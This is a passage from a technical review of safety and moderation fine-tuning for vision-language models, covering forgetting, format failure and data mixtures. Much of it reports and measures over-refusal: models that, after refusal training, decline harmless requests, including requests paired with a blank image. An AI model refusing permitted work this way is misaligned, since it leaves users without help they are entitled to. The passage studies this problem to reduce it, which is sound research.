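| Request with a blank white image | 42.15% | 48.65% |
| Request alone | 17.62% | 37.95% |

A white image contains nothing harmful, so nothing in it could have caused the refusals. Before the training, both models had responded acceptably to over 99% of the safe situations. Ding and colleagues conclude that the training made the models overcautious about visual input. The evidence is good for Qwen2-VL, which refused more than twice as often with a white image as with none. It is weaker for InternVL2.5, which refused 38% of the requests without any image, so most of its caution had little to do with vision.

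InternVL2.5 also refused more often than Qwen2-VL in all three conditions, yet its scores on the general benchmarks fell far less. A model can evidently start refusing many requests for advice and still answer multiple-choice questions about charts. A high refusal rate on requests for advice is therefore poor evidence that refusals caused a drop on MMMU, and testing that explanation requires counting the refusals on MMMU itself.

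In the same paper, MiniCPM-V 2.6 dropped from 46.00 to 4.33 on MMMU after training on text-only refusal data, but by less than 5 points on each of four other tests. MMMU consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, so random guessing would have scored much higher than 4%. Unless 4.33 is a misprint for 44.33, the model had almost stopped giving valid answers on that test.

### Over-refusal on MOSSBench

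MOSSBench measures over-refusal directly, using 300 harmless requests with images that might lead an overcautious model to refuse. Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard training raised InternVL2.5's refusal rate on these requests from 5.67% to 87.33%.

More recently, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests to point at something in a picture, such as a place where someone could use drugs unseen. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. They call this increase modest compared with earlier methods, citing rates of 95.0% after VLGuard training and 64.0% after Think-in-Safety, which trains on written safety reasoning.

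Those two figures come from Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, who ran both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking as baselines for their own.

| Model | Training | Refusals before | Refusals after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | VLGuard | 5.67% | 87.33% | Ding and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | VLGuard | 27.00% | 98.33% | Rong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | VLGuard | 21.00% | 95.00% | Rong and colleagues |
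| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Think-in-Safety | 21.00% | 64.00% | Rong and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Pointing refusals and ordinary data | 15.3% | 24.7% | Shayegani and colleagues |
| VisionReasoner-7B | Pointing refusals and ordinary data | 2.3% | 13.0% | Shayegani and colleagues |

The cited figures match the original, but the two studies are only loosely comparable. Rong and colleagues tested the "Thinking" version of the model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, whereas Shayegani and colleagues tested the ordinary version with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The training sets also differed greatly. Refusals made up about two thirds of VLGuard's examples but less than a tenth of those used by Shayegani and colleagues, who added many harmless requests to prevent over-refusal.

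Those harmless examples seem to have done much to keep the model from refusing too often. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the safety examples that asked for a written answer, both harmful and harmless, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%. The only refusals left in the training data were responses to requests to point, yet the model became much more likely to refuse ordinary written questions.

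### Refusal training and the form of the answer

Refusal training can also disrupt the format of a model's answers to ordinary questions. After VLGuard training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average score on five general tests fell from 77.98 to 16.94. Rong and colleagues say the model tended not to use the required format, such as a boxed final answer, and overfitted to the safety data.

The score on POPE supports them. Its questions about objects have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%. The trained model scored 19.2%. Unless it recognised objects less accurately than by guessing, at most 38% of its answers were valid. Rong and colleagues also froze the image encoder and projector during this training, so the language model received the same visual information as before.

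The results on the other tests also suggest format failure. After VLGuard training, the model kept 6% of its original score on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, but 49% on MM-Vet, where a language model grades open-ended answers. After Think-in-Safety training, the same base model's ScienceQA score fell from 91.92 to 39.51, while its MathVista score fell only from 60.00 to 58.90. The model is unlikely to have forgotten so much school science while keeping nearly all of its visual mathematics, so a change in how it answered is more likely. The halved MM-Vet score after VLGuard training could also reflect refusals or some real forgetting.

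An ablation by Shayegani and colleagues shows how much the form of a refusal can matter. Their base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 65.5% on PointArena, which asks a model to locate things in images. Training on ordinary pointing examples along with the refusals kept the score at 65.4%. Training without any examples that contained real coordinates lowered it to 6.7%.

The researchers also tried a different kind of refusal with the same mixture. Instead of refusing in a plain sentence, the model learnt to return its usual structured answer, with the refusal in the label field and meaningless coordinates. PointArena success was then 52.5%, compared with 6.7% for plain-sentence refusals, so most of the collapse came from teaching the model to leave its usual output format. The ablation doesn't show whether the model that scored 6.7% could still have found the objects if forced to give coordinates.

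### What this implies for moderation labels

None of these refusal rates can predict the effect of training on moderation data. A set of moderation verdicts contains no apologies and normally includes many harmless images that the model should call safe, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on it to refuse 87% of harmless requests.

The way the habit forms is more likely to carry over from VLGuard to LlavaGuard. VLGuard contains at most about 2,000 refusals, so three passes through the data expose a model to their usual opening, an apology, up to about 6,000 times. The apology spread to harmless requests even though the data also included 1,000 harmless examples with ordinary answers. LlavaGuard's training repeated the opening of its safety record more than twice as often and included no ordinary questions, so a habit of writing safety records could plausibly spread in the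 same way.

A count of apologies would miss this problem. If a model with the habit were shown a white square and asked for seven times eight, it might reply that the image is safe, which doesn't answer the question but isn't a refusal in the usual sense. Automatic counts can also mistake correct answers for refusals. To decide during training whether a model had refused, Rong and colleagues searched its answers for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". That rule would count a moderator as refusing when it correctly rated an image "unsafe".

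The VLGuard results also weaken the case that QwenGuard lost its visual ability. They show that training on a few thousand narrow examples can push a capable model below chance, probably without destroying most of its knowledge. But they don't prove that the same happened to QwenGuard, and they have little bearing on models trained only on labels. The Qwen2-VL models trained to give one-word verdicts on memes lost only a few points and did not collapse.

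### Tests that would separate the causes

Three tests would help to establish why a score fell. The table gives the result to expect if a single cause were responsible.

| Test | Lost ability | Wrong form | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the answer to the listed options | Score stays low | Score recovers | Score recovers |
| Judge free-form answers | Relevant but wrong answers | Right answers in the wrong form, or unrequested verdicts | Refusals |
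| Train briefly on general data | Slow recovery | Fast recovery | Fast recovery |

**Constrained answers.** The researcher takes the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of letting the model write freely. *The Cost of Language* scores BLINK this way, using the letters A to D for every question. Limiting the choice to the letters each question offers would make every answer valid, so the score would measure $a$ directly. If QwenGuard scored close to 55% this way, its visual ability would be largely intact.

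A low score would be harder to interpret. A model that almost always starts its replies with a bracket gives all the letters tiny probabilities, and their order may be close to random even if the model could work out the answer. Adding "The correct option is" before the letter might help. Scoring by letter probabilities also prevents a reasoning model from thinking before it answers, so researchers should score the original model the same way.

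They should correct the scores for guessing too. A natural measure of how much ability survives is

$$\frac{a_{\text{after}} - c}{a_{\text{before}} - c}$$

where $c$ is chance. If chance is 35%, a fall from 55% to 45% leaves the model with 82% of its raw accuracy but only half of its advantage over guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses a similar correction to measure how well a 3-billion-parameter model does without the images. On BLINK it kept 83% of its accuracy, but only 27% after the correction.

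With **judged free-form answers**, a person or a language model reads each full reply and marks it as right, wrong, a refusal or an unrequested verdict. This gives separate estimates of $f$ and $r$, which constrained answers can't provide. *MMBench* reports part of this information by listing each model's accuracy under rule-based matching and the gain from having a language model identify the chosen option. A large gain means that the model often gave the right answer in a form the rules couldn't match. A small gain is less informative, because a judge can't credit an ability that doesn't show in the reply. For example, a moderation model that replies "safe" to every question would appear unable to answer them, even if it had kept the ability.

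If brief training on a few hundred general examples restores most of a model's lost score, the model probably hadn't lost the ability, because so few examples could hardly teach it again. Text-only multiple-choice questions could remind a model to answer with a letter, but they couldn't teach it to judge which of two points in an image is nearer. If training on them restored the model's score on BLINK, which tests such judgments, that would be strong evidence that the visual skill had survived.

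The researcher should give the original model the same extra training, to show how much of the gain is new learning, and repeat the moderation tests in case the recovery training has undone what the model learnt about harmful content. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues report a recovery test, although one would take only a few hundred examples, far less training than they had already done.

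## How much general data the mixture needs

To prevent forgetting, a developer can mix general data into the moderation training from the start. The right amount is less clear. Researchers usually report it as a percentage of examples, but at the same percentage, moderation data can provide almost none of the training signal or a large part of it.

### Share of examples and share of training

As in Xuanwu's training, the total loss of a mixture is a weighted sum of the moderation loss and the general loss. Call the weight on moderation $\lambda$. Developers seldom set it directly. It follows from the number of examples of each kind, $n$, the average length of their answers in tokens, $\ell$, and the way the software averages the loss. If the software averages over all answer tokens, then

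$$\lambda = \frac{n_{\text{mod}}\,\ell_{\text{mod}}}{n_{\text{mod}}\,\ell_{\text{mod}} + n_{\text{gen}}\,\ell_{\text{gen}}}$$

If it averages within each example first, the lengths drop out and $\lambda$ is simply the share of examples.

Suppose a training set has 30 moderation examples and 70 general ones, and each general answer is 200 tokens long. The moderation examples contribute 30 of the 14,030 answer tokens if their answers are one-token labels, and 4,500 of 18,500 if their answers are 150-token rationales.

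| How the software averages the loss | $\lambda$ with one-word labels | $\lambda$ with 150-token rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Over all answer tokens | 0.2% | 24% |
| By the square root of answer length, as for Qwen3-VL | 2.9% | 27% |
| Within each example first | 30% | 30% |

A developer may not know which row applies. The last row applies if each processor handles one example at a time and averages its own loss before the results are combined, even if the code appears to average over tokens.

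Even $\lambda$ only roughly measures how much the moderation data changes the weights. When the model predicts a target token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. Once the model gives each token in the opening of a JSON record a probability of 0.999, that gradient is only 1/500 as large as it is for a token at 0.5. Long, formulaic rationales therefore affect the weights less than their length suggests. But thousands of near-identical verdicts produce gradients in similar directions, while the gradients from varied general answers partly cancel out, so the moderation data can have a large effect even when $\lambda$ is small.

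### A controlled comparison on fine-grained recognition

The closest controlled evidence comes from training VLMs to name the exact species of a bird or model of an aircraft, which, like moderation, means sorting images into fixed categories. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the VLM InternVL on 558,000 alignment examples, then on different combinations of 665,000 general examples and a fine-grained dataset. They trained one version on the fine-grained data as a separate last stage, and another on both kinds together, sampled 1:1.

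| Test | General only | Fine-grained only | General, then fine-grained | Mixed 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 65.31 | – | 48.67 | 65.02 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 27.36 | – | 13.45 | 26.79 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 42.43 | – | 20.36 | 41.11 |
| InfographicsVQA | 30.27 | – | 18.89 | 28.34 |
| MathVista | 22.6 | – | 16.7 | 23.2 |
| POPE | 87.6 | – | 83.39 | 87.6 |
| **General average** | 45.93 | – | 33.58 | 45.34 |
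| Aircraft | – | 69.45 | 68.4 | 66.03 |
| Birds | – | 83.43 | 83.32 | 83.84 |
| Flowers | – | 93.54 | 92.66 | 92.19 |
| Food | – | 94.25 | 94.03 | 94.46 |
| Dogs | – | 84.41 | 84.51 | 85.33 |
| Vegetables and fruit | – | 91.79 | 91.65 | 90.77 |
| **Fine-grained average** | – | 86.15 | 85.76 | 85.44 |

The general average fell by 12.4 points with the separate last stage and by 0.6 with the mixture. Mixing also did little harm to the new skill, and only aircraft recognition was more than a point lower than in the staged version. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with real moderation data. LLaVA-1.5 kept its open-ended score after training on a mixture but lost much of it after a separate stage.

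The worst losses were on tests that require reading. Scores on DocVQA and ChartQA halved, while the score on POPE, which needs only a yes-or-no answer, fell by 4 points. Format failures could explain part of this pattern, since a model trained to name categories may answer "What is the invoice total?" in the wrong format even if it can read the invoice.

Yu and colleagues tested only one ratio, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixture needs to be half general data. The two versions also differ in the order of training as well as in the mix. A last stage with 10% general data might have prevented most of the forgetting. The 1:1 ratio is measured in examples rather than tokens. If the category names averaged 5 tokens and the general answers 100, the fine-grained data would have made up only about 5% of the answer tokens.

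### VLGuard's two recipes

Researchers have been testing mixtures with refusal data for longer than with moderation data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the dataset behind many of the over-refusal results, and tested two training recipes for it on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. The mixed recipe adds VLGuard to the model's ordinary instruction data and repeats that stage of training. The post-hoc recipe trains the finished model on VLGuard's roughly 3,000 pairs of requests and answers, plus 5,000 examples from the original training data.

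VLGuard's reported share of LLaVA-1.5's mixture is 0.3%. That figure matches its 2,000 images, but its 3,000 pairs would make up about 0.45%. Either way, this tiny share changed the 7-billion-parameter model's behaviour almost completely.

| Share of requests answered (%) | Original | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless images | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Requests about unsafe images | 72.62 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
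| Harmless questions that sound harmful | 91.20 | 82.40 | 80.80 |

So a model can learn a new behaviour even when examples of it make up a very small share of the training data, provided the prompt shows when to use it. Moderation may need a larger share, because the language model inside LLaVA had already learnt to refuse, whereas a platform's definitions of spam or harassment may be new to the model.

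When Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 general examples, the share of harmless questions the model answered fell to 41.6%, but its average on general visual tests was 61.57, close to the original model's 61.42. Adding 5,000 text-only instructions instead of image examples raised the share answered to 81.1%. In this case, the general data mainly kept the model willing to answer, even when it contained no images.

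They then varied the safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples while holding the general data constant. If they again used 5,000 general examples, the safety share ranged from about 2% to 29%. A small number of safety examples was enough to stop the model from complying with plainly worded harmful requests, and larger numbers made it more robust to adversarial text added to a request. The model still answered harmless questions. This is close to the experiment we need for moderation, but it measured harmful answers and over-refusal, not general capability.

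A later test of the mixed recipe was less favourable. Ding and colleagues compared both recipes on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench, multi-image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.13 | 36.44 | 50.46 |
| Mixed | 31.73 | 33.22 | 37.35 |
| Post-hoc | 31.06 | 33.00 | 44.96 |

On the multi-image tasks, the mixed model scored 7.6 points below the post-hoc one, or about 238 fewer correct answers out of 3,127. This is surprising, because more than 99% of its training examples were general. One possible explanation is that LLaVA-1.5's instruction data has at most one image per question. If the model began refusing or giving malformed answers when given several images, nothing in the general data would have corrected it. VLGuard also may not have caused the whole drop. The mixed recipe repeats a long stage of training, and the comparison has no repeat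 without VLGuard to show how much scores vary between runs. On MMStar and MMMU, the two recipes scored almost the same.

Ding and colleagues seem to have used much less general data in their post-hoc runs than Zong and colleagues recommended. For InternVL2.5, their settings list 33% general data, which matches the share from VLGuard's own 1,000 harmless examples without the extra 5,000. That model's sharp rise in refusals on MOSSBench is therefore probably not a fair measure of the original recipe.

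### Amount and kind of general data

Three runs in the same paper come closest to measuring how a VLM's general scores change with the proportion of general data. Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's refusals as reasoned answers and trained InternVL2.5-8B on them with different amounts of general data, keeping the learning rate and number of passes the same.

| General data | Q-Bench | MMStar | MMMU | MuirBench | MMT-Bench | Average |
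|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.11 | 62.87 | 54.33 | 51.35 | 60.70 | 60.47 |
| 33% | 72.03 | 62.00 | 52.89 | 45.88 | 59.67 | 58.49 |
| 43% | 72.44 | 62.06 | 54.11 | 51.53 | 60.44 | 60.12 |
| 75% | 74.65 | 62.03 | 54.77 | 47.58 | 59.51 | 59.71 |

More general data did not always help more. Adding just 500 examples, which raised the general share from 33% to 43%, recovered most of the drop in average score. The 75% mixture added about ten times as many and did slightly worse. Most of the difference between the 43% and 75% mixtures comes from MuirBench, which tests questions about several images. The 500 examples came from M4-Instruct, a dataset that includes multi-image questions, while the larger set came from other sources. The same 500 examples raised MuirBench by 6 points in a model trained on text-only refusals. Apparently, a small amount of data that trains a skill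 the model might lose can protect that skill better than a large amount of other data. MIRage, the paper's own method, used only 11% general data.

A text-only study supports this conclusion by analogy. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on mixtures of 17% medical questions and 83% general data, changing only the source of the general data. Across eight public datasets, the average score on four general tests ranged from 35.91 to 38.81, against 39.00 for the original model. On hard mathematics problems, the original model scored 23.34 and the trained models scored between 15.41 and 22.30, so a poor choice of general dataset could lower the score by about a third even at 83% of the mixture.

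The best mixture, which averaged 39.21, used general data that came partly from Llama itself. Llama wrote 100,000 plausible user requests, each prompted only by the marker that opens a user's turn. Three models then wrote three answers each to every request and scored all nine, and the highest-scoring answer went into the training set. Using a single unfiltered answer from Llama per request did almost as well, at 38.81.

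Generating general data with the model itself is useful because developers of open-weight models often withhold their training data. Shayegani and colleagues used a similar method for VLMs. They asked each base model harmless pointing questions and kept only the answers that located the right object, which gave them examples in the model's own style. A platform could do the same with ordinary questions about its own images before moderation training.

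### Ratio studies in text-only models

Other text-only studies do vary the proportion of general data, although they can't show what a VLM would forget. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, to solve simple equations. The test for forgetting was MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

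| Mathematics to MultiNLI | MultiNLI share of examples | Mathematics accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |

A 6.2% share of general data prevented the collapse with almost no loss in mathematics. The collapse was probably largely a failure to answer in the right format, because the model scored below the roughly 33% that guessing among three options would give. After training on equations alone, it may have responded with numbers to many questions about sentences.

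The result is limited evidence that a small share of general data is enough. The model trained on the same task used to test forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show whether 6.2% would protect abilities outside the mixture. That share also amounted to about 26,000 MultiNLI examples for each pass through the 392,702 mathematics examples. A developer who used the same 15:1 ratio with LlavaGuard's 4,571 training examples would have only about 300 general examples to cover everything else the model can do.

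General data can also weaken what the specialised data teaches. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 4,000 text-only refusal examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. As the general share rose, the models kept more of their ability but resisted harmful requests less well. This conflict may be weaker for moderation than for refusals, because most general examples teach a model to respond helpfully to whatever the user asks. That works against refusing a request, but not against giving a verdict when a prompt asks for one.

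### Substitutes for general data

If general data is scarce, the simplest option is to sample it more often. Drawing each general example twice as often has the same average effect on the loss as doubling its weight. But neither adds variety. A model trained ten times on each of 500 questions may memorise the answers, and it gets no practice in skills those questions don't use.

Extra weight can also distort what the model learns within a single answer. *SafeVision* increased the loss weight of the most critical tokens. Performance improved at first, but too much weight made the model concentrate on those tokens and neglect the rest of the answer. The same could happen if a developer gave one-word labels a very large weight.

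The second option is to train in stages. The fine-grained comparison suggests that developers should avoid ending on specialised data alone, although doing so may not harm moderation itself. In TikTok's cascade, the best F1 was about the same whether the moderation examples came last or were mixed in throughout. But mixing from the start requires access to the original training data, which is why Ding and colleagues couldn't apply VLGuard's mixed recipe to Qwen2-VL or InternVL2.5. Most platforms will also lack that access, so they will need a separate stage that includes substitute general data.

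A lower learning rate limits forgetting in a different way from general data. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big[\lambda\,g_{\text{mod}} + (1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{gen}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the two $g$ terms are the gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. General data changes the direction of the step. The learning rate changes only its length, so lowering it slows down moderation learning and forgetting together. That is useful if the model learns to moderate well before it forgets much, and otherwise it only postpones the problem.

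None of the moderation studies isolates the effect of the learning rate. The only hint comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained four VLMs on the reasoned version of VLGuard with the same share of general data. Qwen2-VL was trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and lost 2.3 points on the general average. The other three were trained at half that rate. InternVL2.5 lost 2.0 points, almost as much as Qwen2-VL, while the other two lost 0.5 and 0.2, so differences between the models may matter more than the learning rate.

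The evidence for LoRA as a substitute is stronger, but it also comes mainly from text-only refusal training. Mou and colleagues compared LoRA without general data to full fine-tuning with and without general data. The attack column gives the share of adversarial prompts that still drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Training | General data | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
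| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full | 0% | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full | 75% | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA | 0% | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full | 0% | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full | 75% | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA | 0% | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

With LoRA, both models kept almost all of their mathematics scores and still blocked more attacks than after full fine-tuning on the mixture. Adding three general examples for every refusal recovered only 1 of the 11 points Qwen lost on MATH-500. After full fine-tuning on refusals alone, Llama scored 9 on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

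Their explanation is that LoRA's added matrices act mostly in directions that the original weights use little, so they interfere less with those weights. They also trained on code and finance data, where the separation was less clear and general performance suffered more. Moderation could be more like those subjects than like refusal, because it also requires new knowledge. The hateful-meme results are encouraging, though, because Qwen2-VL lost no more than 3.4 points on any general test after plain SFT with LoRA and no general data.

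But LoRA doesn't always reduce forgetting. Zong and colleagues measured how much text ability the language model Vicuna lost when LLaVA's developers turned it into a VLM. At 7 billion parameters, the average of two text benchmarks fell from 55.5 to 49.0 with full fine-tuning and to 46.8 with LoRA. At 13 billion, the two methods scored almost the same. LoRA restricts the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. That restriction may protect the model enough over 4,000 training examples but not over 665,000, especially since developers usually train LoRA at a higher learning rate.

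### The missing proportion sweep

No published study appears to have varied the share of moderation data in a VLM's training set and measured both moderation accuracy and general capability. A useful study would keep the moderation set fixed at, for example, 20,000 examples and add different amounts of general data. It would train two models on each mixture, one with one-word moderation labels and one with 150-token rationales for the same images. The token shares below assume that answers in the general data are 200 tokens long.

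| Moderation share of examples | General examples added | Token share with labels | Token share with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 2,200 | 4.3% | 87% |
| 70% | 8,600 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 30% | 46,700 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 10% | 180,000 | 0.06% | 8% |

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a run on general data alone, which the Xuanwu study lacked, with the same number of answer tokens as each mixture. The second would separate the effect of moderation's share of the tokens from that of its share of the examples. In the 30% mixture, counting each label token 150 times in the loss would give the labels the same weight as the rationales. If the model trained on labels and the model trained on rationales then lost the same amount of general capability, the weight on moderation would probably matter more than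 the wording of the answers.

The researchers should repeat the sweep at about 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters, because larger models may have more capacity to learn both skills but also more general capability to lose. They should also test LoRA at a few of the mixture proportions. For moderation, they should report recall and false positive rates under both the training policy and policies the model wasn't trained on. For general capability, they should report the share of valid answers and separate scores for reading text, reasoning and instruction following.

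The tests must also be large enough to detect small losses. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$ for $N$ questions. Detecting a one-point loss at two standard errors then takes about 4,000 questions, far more than MMMU's 900. The comparison would also need several runs with different random seeds, at least for the smallest model.

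The training itself would take little compute. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on about 8,000 examples in under an hour on two A100 GPUs. At that rate, training a model of that size on all six mixtures with one form of answer would take fewer than 100 GPU hours, not counting the controls and repeats.

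## Whether the form of the labels and the training method matter more than the mixture

Besides adding general data, a developer can limit forgetting by changing what the moderation examples teach the model to write, or by replacing SFT with RL so that the model learns from its own answers. Piao and colleagues did both in SafeGuard-VL, a two-stage method for Qwen2.5-VL-7B whose published recipe includes no general data.

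### SafeGuard-VL's two stages

The first stage trains the model to describe harmful images without judging them. The team collected about 100,000 images from the internet, including sexual, violent and illegal content. Qwen2.5-VL captioned each one, typically leaving out the explicit details, and Gemma 27B added them. For example, Qwen might write "Two men stand close together in a kitchen", and Gemma might add "and one is holding a bloody knife". The team then used SFT to train Qwen2.5-VL on the completed captions.

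The team aimed to keep Qwen's wording and add only what it had omitted, but may not have managed this. According to the paper's main text, Gemma had to leave the neutral parts of a caption unchanged. The published prompt, however, instructed Gemma to delete descriptions unrelated to the harm, such as scenery and bystanders, and to expand the rest in detail. Captions written this way would be further from Qwen's style and would train it to ignore the ordinary parts of a picture, which general benchmarks often include questions about.

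The second stage applies GRPO to LlavaGuard's training set. The model receives an image and a policy, and each answer earns a reward if its verdict matches the label under that policy. The reward doesn't depend on the wording of the explanation.

### The trade-off inside the method

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.08 | 41.71 | 56.92 |
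| SFT on LlavaGuard's records (QwenGuard) | 84.57 | 43.56 | 35.98 |
| RL only | 71.78 | 62.39 | 57.02 |
| SFT on captions without restored details | – | 53.22 | 54.51 |
| SFT on captions with restored details | – | 66.96 | 53.37 |
| Captions with restored details, then RL | – | 72.16 | 53.09 |

RL alone kept all four general-capability scores within 1.3 points of the original model's. It gained only about half as much as SFT on LlavaGuard's own test but far more on UnsafeBench, which uses a different policy. However, the form of the answer differed as well as the training method, since only QwenGuard had to reproduce rationales.

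The full method produced the best moderation results but lowered the general average by 3.8 points. Almost all of that loss came from the caption stage, and the RL stage barely changed it. Compared with RL alone, the full method scored 9.8 points higher on UnsafeBench and 3.9 points lower on the general tests. Piao and colleagues call general capability stable across these variants. They also claim that the caption stage preserves it, but the chart they cite shows the model trained by RL alone, which never saw the captions.

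The captions improved moderation a great deal, even though they contained no verdicts. On UnsafeBench's political images, the score rose from 23 to 77 after the caption stage. Much of the original model's weakness therefore seems to have been a failure to notice or mention what was in the picture. However, the score on self-harm fell from 55 to 45.

The version without restored details is the most puzzling because its general average still fell by 2.4 points, even though its training captions were presumably written by Qwen2.5-VL itself. This suggests that training a model on its own answers can sometimes reduce its general capability.

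### Whether RL forgets less because it learns less

RL may forget less only because it learns less, in which case a developer could get the same result by stopping SFT early. The policy experiment on SafeEditBench, in which the same team trained the same model with both methods, gives some reason to suspect this. Training on the strictest policy, L5, raised the score under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 with SFT, but only to 72.9 with RL. On L4, however, RL did slightly better than SFT, at 75.2 against 73.7. The team published no general capability scores for these matched runs, though such scores would have been more informative than the comparison with QwenGuard.

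RL also did little to help the model follow unfamiliar policies. The model trained by RL on LlavaGuard's data scored 45.59 on SafeEditBench, below the untrained model's 48.68. Training on edited image pairs raised the score to 49.43. The test is too small for any of these differences to mean much.

Research on text models suggests that RL's advantage is real. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, varying the settings for each method. Among versions with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained by RL kept more of their earlier abilities.

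They then looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved on prompts from the new task. If $\pi_0$ gives the original probabilities and $\pi$ the new ones, one version is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose that the original model, shown a violating image, calls it safe with a probability of 0.5, unsafe in a plain sentence with a probability of 0.4, and unsafe in a JSON record with a probability of 0.1. RL that rewards both correct answers could raise their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, keeping their ratio. SFT on JSON records would push the JSON answer's probability towards 1. Both models would always be right, but the divergence from the original model would be 0.69 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues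 prove that, in a simplified setting, RL converges on the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

In their experiments on a small image-recognition network, this version of the divergence explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. Exchanging $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ raised that to 96%, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. So RL seems to cause less forgetting partly because it changes the model less, measured by its outputs rather than its weights.

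The training algorithm may not matter much. When the team trained the small network on answers chosen to minimise the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL.

But the divergence can't be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which RL moved the output probabilities further than SFT did but preserved earlier tasks better. RL can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models trained on mathematics got worse at some of their training problems while improving on others.

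### Refusals rewritten as reasoning

Experiments with refusal data show how much the form of the answer can matter when the method is still SFT. Ding and colleagues had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, rewrite the answers to VLGuard's 2,000 unsafe examples. Each new answer briefly explained why the request was unsafe and then gave a safe response. The images, requests and 1,000 harmless examples stayed the same. The table shows the points lost with the original refusals and with the reasoned answers.

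| Model | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench, multi-image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.1 → 1.7 | 3.4 → 0.8 | 5.5 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.1 → 1.0 | 9.4 → 6.3 | 17.1 → 1.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.1 → 0.9 | 1.7 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 20.7 → 3.3 | 17.8 → 3.7 | 20.5 → 3.0 |

The reasoned answers reduced every loss. For Qwen2-VL, they recovered most of the points lost on MMStar and MMT-Bench but only a third of those lost on MMMU. The learning rate may explain the rest of the MMMU loss. When the team later trained Qwen2-VL on other reasoned safety data at a fifth of the learning rate, the model scored 51.2 on MMMU, about the same as before training. The Qwen2-VL comparison is also less reliable than the others because another group had trained the version with refusals.

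The new answers also made the models less cautious. On MSSBench, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 64% to 91% in safe situations but fell from 62% to 23% in unsafe ones. Some of its earlier accuracy in unsafe situations probably came from refusing indiscriminately, since it had refused many harmless requests even when they came with a blank image.

### MIRage and the effect of an apology

Ding and colleagues also built MIS (Multi-Image Safety), a training set of about 4,000 safety examples with two images each. Every answer identifies what is in the images, reasons about the risk they create together, and then responds safely. Their fine-tuning method, MIRage, adds 500 general questions, and they trained InternVL2.5-8B on the full set.

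| Training | Average of five general tests | MSSBench, safe situations |
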